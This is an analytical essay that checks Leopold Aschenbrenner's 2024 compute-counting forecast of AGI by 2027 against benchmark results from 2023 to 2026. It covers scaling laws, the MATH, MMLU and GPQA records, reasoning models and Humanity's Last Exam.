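# AI benchmark progress from 2023 to 2026 as a test of compute-counting forecasts

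## What compute counting is and what it forecast in June 2024

Compute counting is a way of forecasting AI capabilities from the amount of computation used to build AI systems. A forecaster estimates how many tenfold increases in computation to expect by a given year and assumes that each will improve AI systems about as much as earlier ones did. The best-known forecast of this kind is from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

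The end of 2027 is now about a year away, and the scores of successive models on standard tests are the most detailed public record for checking his forecast. How conclusive they are depends on exactly what he forecast.

### The basic terms

The systems in question are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, adjusts the model to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the internet. In shorter stages that follow, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, a method called reinforcement learning (RL).

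Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, released in 2019, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs, so a forecast can be a simple sum.

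Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while answering. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of working before answering uses roughly a hundred times as much as one that writes a hundred. The developer pays for training once, whereas test-time compute adds a cost for every question.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. Because every model gets the same questions, scores from 2023 and 2026 are comparable, at least in principle. But once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, and researchers call it saturated.

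### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner counts compute in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He splits progress into three parts and gives yearly rates for two of them.

The first source of growth is bigger training runs. The training compute of the leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly threefold, for a decade and a half. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for how fast computer chips improve, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its best. Training compute grew faster mainly because companies spent far more money, and also because chipmakers began to design chips specifically for AI.

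Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms add another 0.5 OOMs a year. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, he counts that as one OOM, as if the developer had bought ten times the hardware. He calls the total from hardware and algorithms effective compute. The best evidence for the rate comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on it fell by about half an OOM a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner also points to prices. GPT-4 cost customers about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 had at its launch, though it was much more capable, and about a year later OpenAI was selling models of GPT-4's level for a quarter to a sixth of the price. These prices are indirect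 evidence because, as he concedes in a footnote, they follow the cost of running a model more closely than the cost of training it.

The last part is what he calls unhobbling, which means changes that let a model use ability it already has. His standard example is a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, but would do far better with paper and time. Prompting a model to reason step by step has a similar effect, which he estimates is worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. His list also includes RL from human ratings, tools such as a web browser, longer working memory, and software that gets several copies of a model to plan and to criticise each other's attempts.

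Aschenbrenner gives no yearly rate for unhobbling. He calls it the hardest part to quantify and says only that its gains are of roughly similar magnitude to those from hardware and algorithms. He cites a survey by Epoch AI, which found that such techniques were typically equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute on many benchmarks. He also reports that human raters liked a small model with RL as much as one more than a hundred times larger without it. These partial figures are hard to combine because they depend heavily on the task and several of the techniques overlap.

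With these parts he compares two periods.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw text predictor to chatbot; no figure | from chatbot to agent; no figure |

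Five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a lab in 2027 could train an equivalent model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he expects a second jump of the same size to produce models that outperform people with doctorates. He also expects unhobbling to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that can use a computer and work on a project for weeks.

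His best guess of 5 OOMs is a little generous on his own terms. One OOM a year over the "4 years" he names makes 4, so reaching 5 takes either the top of his range for hardware or a longer period. The period is in fact longer, since the end of 2027 falls almost five years after GPT-4's release and more than five after August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. He counts from that August in a later chapter of Situational Awareness, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. There he expects the largest training cluster (the set of linked chips on which a developer trains one model) to reach 2 OOMs above GPT-4's by about 2026 and 3 OOMs only by about 2028. So the 5 holds up, though with less margin than "4 years" suggests.

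The comparison with the past is weaker. Hardware supplied at least 3.5 of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about 2 of those hardware OOMs came in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Aschenbrenner describes that step as an unusual overhang, the move from a small experiment to a whole data centre. A developer can make that move only once, so his forecast for the later period relies much more on algorithms, the input that outsiders find hardest to measure.

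### What the sum implies for December 2026

Aschenbrenner published no figure for December 2026, but his rates imply one. The table below shows it calculated in two ways, by applying 1 OOM a year from each of the two possible starting dates and by spreading his totals for the end of 2027 evenly over the period from GPT-4's release to that date.

| Way of counting | OOMs above GPT-4 by December 2026 | As a factor |
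|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year from the release (March 2023) | 3.7 | about 5,000 |
| 1 OOM a year from the end of training (August 2022) | 4.3 | about 20,000 |
| Low end of his range (3 by end of 2027) | 2.3 | about 200 |
| Best guess (5 by end of 2027) | 3.9 | about 8,000 |
| High end of his range (6 by end of 2027) | 4.7 | about 46,000 |

The central estimates agree fairly well. They imply that models should by now have roughly 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4 had, about three-quarters as many orders of magnitude as separated GPT-4 from GPT-2.

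The low and high ends of the forecast range differ by a factor of more than 200 in effective compute. At the low end, the past three and three-quarter years have brought less growth than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he puts very roughly at 3 OOMs. At the high end, they have brought nearly as much as the whole step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The level of effective compute that the best guess assigns to December 2026 would have arrived around April 2026 on the fast path, and would not arrive until the middle of 2029 on the slow one. Real training runs also grow in large steps as new data centres open, so even a correct yearly rate could be off by half an OOM in any given month.

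None of this includes unhobbling, which could outweigh the rest. In June 2024 models could make effective use of only some hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which Aschenbrenner estimated was equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. If they learned to use millions, equivalent to months of thought, test-time compute would rise by 4 OOMs. To convert this into training compute, he uses a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play made up for about 1 OOM less in training. At a similar ratio, 4 OOMs at test time would be equivalent to about 3 in pretraining. This single item on the unhobbling list would then add as much as the low end of his forecast for hardware and algorithms together. He presents this as a hypothetical, and the ratio from a board game may well not apply to language.

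*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's scorecard of the essay's dated forecasts, counts this passage among the clearest successes because OpenAI released o1, the first model trained for long reasoning in this way, only months later. The credit seems mostly fair, but Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI that spring, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he foresaw this development or knew what his colleagues were already trying.

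### Three claims in one forecast

"Count the OOMs" sounds like one claim, but it contains three, and someone could accept any of them while rejecting the others.

The claim about inputs is that training compute and algorithmic efficiency will each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. The compute half can be checked by counting chips, money and electricity, but not with benchmarks. Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest cluster in about 2026 would be equivalent to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

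The algorithmic half is harder to measure, partly because the leading companies have stopped publishing their efficiency gains. An algorithm's gain in effective compute is defined as the amount of extra hardware that would have produced the same improvement in performance, so it is circular to infer algorithmic progress from rising scores and then use it to explain those scores. Avoiding this requires measuring efficiency on one set of tasks and testing the forecast on others, which takes controlled training experiments that few people outside the companies can afford.

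In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claims that each OOM of effective compute brings a similar gain in ability. He writes that "with each OOM of effective compute, models predictably, reliably get better," and cites a consistent trend across more than fifteen OOMs. Benchmarks bear on this claim, but they measure the finished product, which combines hardware, algorithms and unhobbling. Scores can therefore rise without any increase in pretraining compute. Aschenbrenner reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran its agent tasks on versions of GPT-4 that all shared the same pretrained base. The base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI first released, which had further training, scored 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and supporting software reached nearly 40%.

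A quick climb on a benchmark is compatible with steady returns per OOM, with rising returns, and with falling returns hidden by gains from unhobbling. If scores on tests with plenty of room left had instead stopped rising for a long time while clusters kept growing, that would have been strong evidence against the claim about returns, and unhobbling could not have explained it. "Preschooler" and "high-school student" are also not points on a measurable scale, and "a similar gain" in percentage points makes little sense close to 100. A fair test needs a rule for converting OOMs into scores, fixed before the results come in, and Aschenbrenner did not supply one for any benchmark.

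He claims that by 2027 models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs. His confidence varies. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start of the chapter and says near its end that the world is on course for it. In an addendum he claims only that the single most likely year for AGI falls late in this decade.

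No benchmark tests that end point directly, because benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody has already defined and knows how to mark. A research job also includes choosing the problem, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and working for months without a marking scheme. Aschenbrenner expects every benchmark of 2024 to be saturated by 2027, but adds in a footnote that this would mostly reflect how hard it is to write tests that are difficult enough. I agree, and I think saturation would be only weak evidence for his forecast, since people with much more modest expectations also predicted it, whereas a failure to saturate the benchmarks would have been strong evidence against it.

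The end point matters because, as *Situational Awareness* argues in its chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence", automated researchers could then make five or more orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains within a year, compressing a decade of human work. The chapter considers several bottlenecks, including limited compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and concludes that none is certain to slow progress. The steady rate of one order of magnitude a year was therefore meant to hold only until AI took over the research.

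Aschenbrenner says that handover has started. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports on his investor letter of 24 November 2026, which says AI already advances one and a half times to twice as fast as it used to. He expects 2027 alone to bring as much progress as three ordinary years, with a range of two to six. His fund projects that Claude models will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He therefore keeps the deadline he set in 2024, but he now expects the trend lines to bend upwards, where before he extended them straight. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) presents the 2028 date as a flat prediction, whereas Faisal reports that he calls it plausible and highly uncertain.

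He also has a large financial interest in being right. His hedge fund, which bears the essay's name, lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. It has kept an early stake in Anthropic, according to *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). The fund came after the essay, so his financial interest is a reason for caution about his recent forecasts more than about the 2024 calculation.

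### The risks he named himself

Aschenbrenner discussed what might break the trend, which critics often say trend extrapolation ignores. He devoted a section of the chapter to what he calls the data wall, where he wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

Pretraining consumes text, and the supply of text is finite. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, holds over 100 trillion in raw form, but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion, much of it spam. Specialised material is scarcer, and all public computer code comes to a few trillion tokens. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the research he cites found that the benefit disappears after about sixteen passes. Beyond that point more chips would not help much, and the first two parts of his sum would no longer predict ability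 well, even if spending continued on schedule.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* suggests that training data will run short later than that. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that images, video and audio could perhaps triple the available data. By 2030 it expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Even the low figure is over a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, a little more than 3 OOMs, and Aschenbrenner's forecast needed at most 3 OOMs from hardware by the end of 2027. On these estimates, data would not run short until after his deadline. However, the range is very wide, and a count of existing tokens gives little indication of whether a trillion tokens of video would improve a model as much as a trillion tokens of good prose.

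Aschenbrenner expected developers to find ways for models to learn more from less data. He compared pretraining to skimming a dense mathematics textbook, whereas a student reads two pages, thinks, tries a problem, fails and tries again. RL and synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training, might let a model learn as the student does. His precedent was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He admitted that finding the equivalent for language models was an open research problem, that companies kept their results secret, and that he was relying partly on the optimism of insiders.

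This answer is awkward for the counting because he also hoped to use RL to unlock test-time compute. His way around the data wall therefore depends on unhobbling, the one part of the sum without a number. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that gains in the two years after the essay came mainly from RL after pretraining, and concludes that this complicates the claim of lawful scaling without breaking it. That seems too lenient to me. If most of the improvement came from a part of the forecast that had no rate, the forecast may have been right about ability while its arithmetic explained rather little of the improvement.

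He listed other ways his forecast could be wrong. Unhobbling might fall short and produce expert chatbots instead of the expert coworkers he expected. New algorithmic gains will get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, though he expected growing investment to make up for it. He thought electric power was probably the biggest single constraint on supply, because new plants and grid connections take years longer to get than chips. He also allowed that a breakthrough in test-time compute could bring AGI earlier than he forecast, before 2027.

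Aschenbrenner's last caveat is that the fast growth depends on gains companies can make only once, such as raising the budget for a training run from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, or redesigning chips for AI alone. He expects these gains to run out by the early 2030s, after which each further OOM would take several times as long. If the build-up does not produce AGI within five to ten years of 2024, he writes, AGI might be a long way out.

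## How compute was turned into expected test scores, 2020 to 2024

Aschenbrenner gave no rule for converting OOMs into test scores, but other researchers had been working on one since 2020. They first used compute to predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and then used loss to predict a score. Hundreds of controlled training runs support the first step. The second is much less certain because it depends on a handful of models and a guess about the shape of the curve relating loss to score.

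### From compute to loss

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 2, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss falls along a power law as compute grows. Ten times the compute, used well, cuts loss by about 11%. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no visible deviation, though the researchers expected it to flatten eventually.

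Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the law with more than 400 models and a formula that separates a model's size from the amount of text it reads:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets bigger and trains on more tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against training data. Kaplan's group advised using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model. Hoffmann's group found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

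*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the commonly used constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34, β ≈ 0.28 and E ≈ 1.69, and gives roughly 20 tokens per parameter as the best split of compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the original data and found that the published constants fit that data poorly, so the last digits of the figures below are unreliable.

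For example, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-3, is enough to train a model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. The size term is then 0.094 and the text term is 0.179, so the loss is 0.273 above the floor. The table repeats this calculation for each additional order of magnitude of compute. Its last column is for a hypothetical test.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Score on an imaginary test |
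|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 0.273 | 1.96 | 20% |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 0.193 | 1.88 | 33% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 0.137 | 1.83 | 50% |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 0.097 | 1.79 | 67% |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 0.069 | 1.76 | 80% |

Every two OOMs of compute halve the loss above the floor, but four OOMs lower the total loss only from 1.96 to 1.76, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 14% to 17%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that with exponents this small, huge multiples of compute can produce modest reductions in loss. It also treats the law as a local fit, which may not hold outside the range where people measured it. The last row of the table needs about three times as much text as the deduplicated Common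 Crawl contains.

The same formula shows what *effective* compute means. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, too few for its size by the later rule. By the formula, its loss is 0.31 above the floor, and a well-balanced model would reach that loss with about two-fifths of the compute. A better split would therefore have had the same effect as about 2.5 times as much compute. Aschenbrenner estimates the gain at three times or more.

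### From loss to a score

A test score cannot follow a power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%. Forecasters usually assume an S-curve instead, on which scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and then level off. In its standard form, each OOM multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by the same factor. On the imaginary test, the smallest model scores 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the next scores 33%, or 1 to 2. The odds double, so the curve predicts 50%, 67% and 80% for the three larger models.

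Scores can therefore show "a similar gain per OOM" in odds but not in percentage points. Here an OOM adds 17 points in the middle of the curve, but only about 5 once scores approach 90%. The prediction is also sensitive to small errors in the early scores. If the second model had scored 30%, 3 points lower, the forecast for the largest would drop from 80% to 68%.

Lukas Finnveden tried this on real data in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published test results for eight sizes of GPT-3 on 11 categories of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, then plotted the scores against loss. Plotting against model size would have been misleading, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. He fitted straight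 lines and S-curves to the scores and used the scaling laws to convert loss back into compute.

Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. Scores on arithmetic and a letter-unscrambling task stayed flat and then rose sharply, while scores on a set of questions that people had written to fool language models had barely begun to rise. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores were at least about 3 orders of magnitude away and more likely than not within 5 or 6. He expected better software to cut perhaps one order of magnitude from that. The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. He was willing to assume this but had no proof.

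Hoffmann's group then revised the scaling law, which lowered the compute needed to reach any given loss. A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), a follow-up to the forecast, estimated by eye that performance that had required 10²⁷ FLOP would now take 10²⁵. If that is about right, correcting the first step moved the forecast by 2 OOMs, half the increase the 2024 essay expected between GPT-4 and now.

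In 2023 Finnveden added GPT-4 to his graphs. OpenAI had reported its scores on only four of the more than twenty tests he had used. GPT-4 scored above the curve on grade-school science questions, below it on pronoun puzzles and on reading with arithmetic, and about as expected on a test of everyday common sense. Its average matched the trend, though Finnveden noted that he would have expected slightly better results given better algorithms and further training. This is a decent result for a curve fitted to much smaller models, but four nearly saturated tests are weak evidence.

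David Owen, of Epoch AI, measured the error more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used eleven model families spanning five OOMs of compute and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When he extrapolated across one OOM, his forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a hard subset of the tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. Compute may therefore be useful for predicting a broad average, but it is much less useful for predicting the score on any one test. The forecast for 2027 also covers several OOMs rather than one.

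Epoch AI's *Direct approach* interprets a model's loss as a measure of how hard its text is to tell from a person's. It uses this measure, rather than test scores, to derive a rough upper limit on the compute needed to automate a task.

### MATH and MMLU

The essay's main evidence for trusting trend lines is one test, MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test, which has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. The best model in the paper scored 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

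Assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, they also estimated that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. A line through their smallest and largest GPT-2 models, which scored 5.4% and 6.9%, gives the same number, so the forecast extrapolated 26 orders of magnitude from a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

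In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the benchmark. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, as he recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Google published a score of 50.3% on the day the forecast fell due. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 52% until 2025.

The score came from Minerva, a model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built from Google's general model PaLM by training it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Their results show how little of the jump came from scale:

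| Parameters | PaLM | After maths training (Minerva) | Minerva, most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Without the maths training, making the model more than sixty times larger raised its score by about 7 points. The training added 25 points at the largest size, and taking a vote among 64 answers added another 17. Size still mattered, since the same training added only half as many points to the smallest model. Hendrycks and colleagues had been right that scale alone would do little, but they overestimated how hard it would be to find what else was needed. Situational Awareness rightly presents the episode as a defeat for sceptics of deep learning, but the episode counts equally against forecasting scores by extending a straight line on a graph.

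MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and university subjects, gives compute counting better support. The forecasters expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and it scored more than 7 points higher. This gain from a better algorithm is what the theory of effective compute requires. The following year the forecasters' median was 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. No one has reported that GPT-4 was trained specifically for the test.

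| Date | System | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 with maths exercises | 6.9% | |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 64 answers per problem | 50.3% | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | 86.4% |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 with further maths training | 69.6% | |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, Google's general model | 53.2% | 90.0% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, maths version, 256 answers per problem | 91.1% | |
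| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | |

Steinhardt also broke down the gain on MATH from Minerva to the May 2023 version of GPT-4. He guessed that about 11 points came from a larger model trained on more text, with size and text in better proportion, and 8 from training on its own correct step-by-step solutions, minus one point because it was trained on less mathematical text. He attributed nearly all of the gain on MMLU to scale.

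On MATH, general models trailed specialised ones for some time. *Gemini* (2023) reports 53.2% for Google's best general model and 52.9% for GPT-4, both below what OpenAI had already reached with targeted training. Wccftech's *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You* quotes Google's 2024 figures for the maths version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 80.6% with a single answer and 91.1% when the system picked from 256 attempts. Results published with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) give 94.8% for o1 and 60.3% for its general model GPT-4o. MATH is no longer a useful measure of the frontier, since by May 2026 Epoch AI listed a best score of 98% on its hardest level.

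Forecasters have improved. Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts were well calibrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the median for a hacking test was 20 points too low. These forecasters used judgement and recent scores, so their success doesn't show that compute counts made the forecasts accurate.

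### The trouble with unhobbling

The MATH record shows the main weakness in the 2024 forecast. Unhobbling has no unit, so a defender can explain almost any score afterwards, attributing a jump to unhobbling and a slow rise to models that are still hobbled. In the Minerva work, the same pretrained PaLM scored 8.8%, 33.6% or 50.3% depending on what Google did with it after pretraining. Counting the orders of magnitude of compute used in pretraining was compatible with all three scores.

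Defenders can reply that unhobbling can be converted into OOMs by estimating how much larger an unaided model would have to be to match the aided one, as Epoch AI's survey of such techniques does. Minerva's results allow a rough version of this calculation. If compute grows in proportion to model size, the three PaLM models span 1.8 OOMs, and their odds of a right answer rise about 2.8-fold per OOM. On the S-curve this implies, the maths training was worth about 1.6 OOMs, and voting another 0.7.

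Those numbers depend on the choice of curve. A straight line through the same PaLM percentages puts the training at 6 OOMs and the whole package at 10. Both curves fit the three points tolerably well, but their estimates differ by nearly 8 OOMs, more than the entire hardware and algorithms forecast for 2027. The conversion can express unhobbling in OOMs only where someone has already measured the curve, and only for that test.

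A better reply is that Aschenbrenner named in advance the changes he expected: long reasoning, computer use, and enough context to learn a job as a new employee does. For reasoning, he also used a rate from the board game Hex, where 4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute is equivalent to about 3 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute.

Minerva's voting was much less efficient. It used 1.8 OOMs more compute for answering and gained about as much as 0.7 OOMs of training compute would on the S-curve, so sampling more answers alone would not have produced the forecast gains. o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did far better. The rise from 60.3% to 94.8% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by twelve, which is equivalent to 2.4 OOMs at PaLM's slope and 3.6 if the odds double with each OOM. Both are in the range he had suggested. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI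 has not published how much pretraining separates the two models, but the result is still a success for a mechanism he named before o1's release.

### What would have counted against the forecast

The essay could have been proved wrong, since unhobbling could not have explained years of flat scores. Aschenbrenner did not set thresholds for most of the ways it could fail, so the right-hand column is a reconstruction.

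| What the essay implied for tests | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| Models match experts on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, "in the next generation or two" (Claude 3 Opus had about 60%, experts about 80%) | Two further generations still near 60% |
| Long reasoning is worth several OOMs | Models that write thousands of tokens before answering score barely higher than models that write hundreds |
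| Chatbots turn into agents | Scores on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, stuck near the 14 to 23% that an early agent reached in 2024 |
| Algorithms keep getting more efficient | The cost of a fixed score stops falling |
| Models saturate every 2024 benchmark by the end of 2027 | A widely used 2024 test with top scores still far from the maximum |

He estimated that the price of getting about half of MATH right had fallen nearly a thousandfold in under two years. His cautious figures, a 20-fold drop from Minerva to GPT-4 and a 30-fold drop from GPT-4 to a small Gemini model, multiply to a 600-fold drop. By either estimate, the price fell so steeply that a levelling-off would have been easy to notice.

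These results would distinguish the forecast progress from a plateau, which some commentators were already announcing in the quiet year after GPT-4. If training text was running out and larger models had little left to gain, scores on new tests should have stalled no matter how much labs spent. A few late techniques such as voting might have added some points before their gains ran out too.

The forecast is harder to distinguish from the view that scores rise only where labs train directly. That view also implies fast gains on GPQA, competition mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers, which lets a lab reward a model for millions of correct ones. Minerva's results give this view some early support. At the largest size, the maths training added 25 points on MATH but only 5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 2 on grade-school word problems. However,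 it also raised the score from 7.1% to 17.6% on undergraduate science problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues had gathered themselves, and GPT-4's MMLU score is hard to attribute to targeted training.

The two views disagree most about tasks unlike anything in a lab's training. Compute counting implies that scores on these tasks should rise as effective compute grows, perhaps with a delay. The rival view implies that scores should stay low until a lab starts training on something similar, and then jump.

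## Science questions and the arrival of reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

Aschenbrenner's most specific forecast about a test was that models would match experts on GPQA's graduate-level science questions within a generation or two, and some did so within months. Much of the rise in scores came after OpenAI and its competitors began training models to reason at length before answering, so GPQA also helps separate the gains due to training compute from those due to what he called unhobbling.

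### GPQA

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's multiple-choice questions so that a capable outsider would usually fail them even with a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Most published results use GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) both give scores of about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts with web access. Aschenbrenner used about 80% for experts. The 65% comes from a larger pool of questions, while Diamond keeps mainly questions that experts had answered correctly, which raises their score.

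| Model's release | Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | 65% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 76% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% |

The GPT-4 score is from the paper that introduced GPQA in November 2023. Epoch AI supplies the scores for Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The three scores from May to December 2024 are from a comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and the last is from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Evaluators use different prompts and numbers of attempts, so small gaps between rows mean little. Claude 3 Opus has 47% here but about 60% in Aschenbrenner's essay, a figure that came from a vote among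 many answers.

The benchmarking company Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA because scores have saturated. On its list of 1 September 2026, the top three models are within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions.

Aschenbrenner was right about this test. If experts score 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained for long reasoning, matched them four months after the essay. If they score 80%, Grok 4 had passed them by July 2025, thirteen months after the essay. The timing is less consistent with steady growth in effective compute. Scores rose 11 points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then 26 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1.

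### Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared top scores on the older tests, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised a harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. They gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer.

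The first scores were low partly because of this filter. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, while o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. The filter kept questions that particular models had got wrong, so a new model that was no better overall could score slightly higher by making different mistakes.

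Scores then climbed quickly. *ReThinker* (2026) reports a score of about 25% for Grok 4, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that the best score on the public leaderboard was about 38% in February 2026. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic. Several generations of models have come out since February 2026, so the best score is probably well above 38% now.

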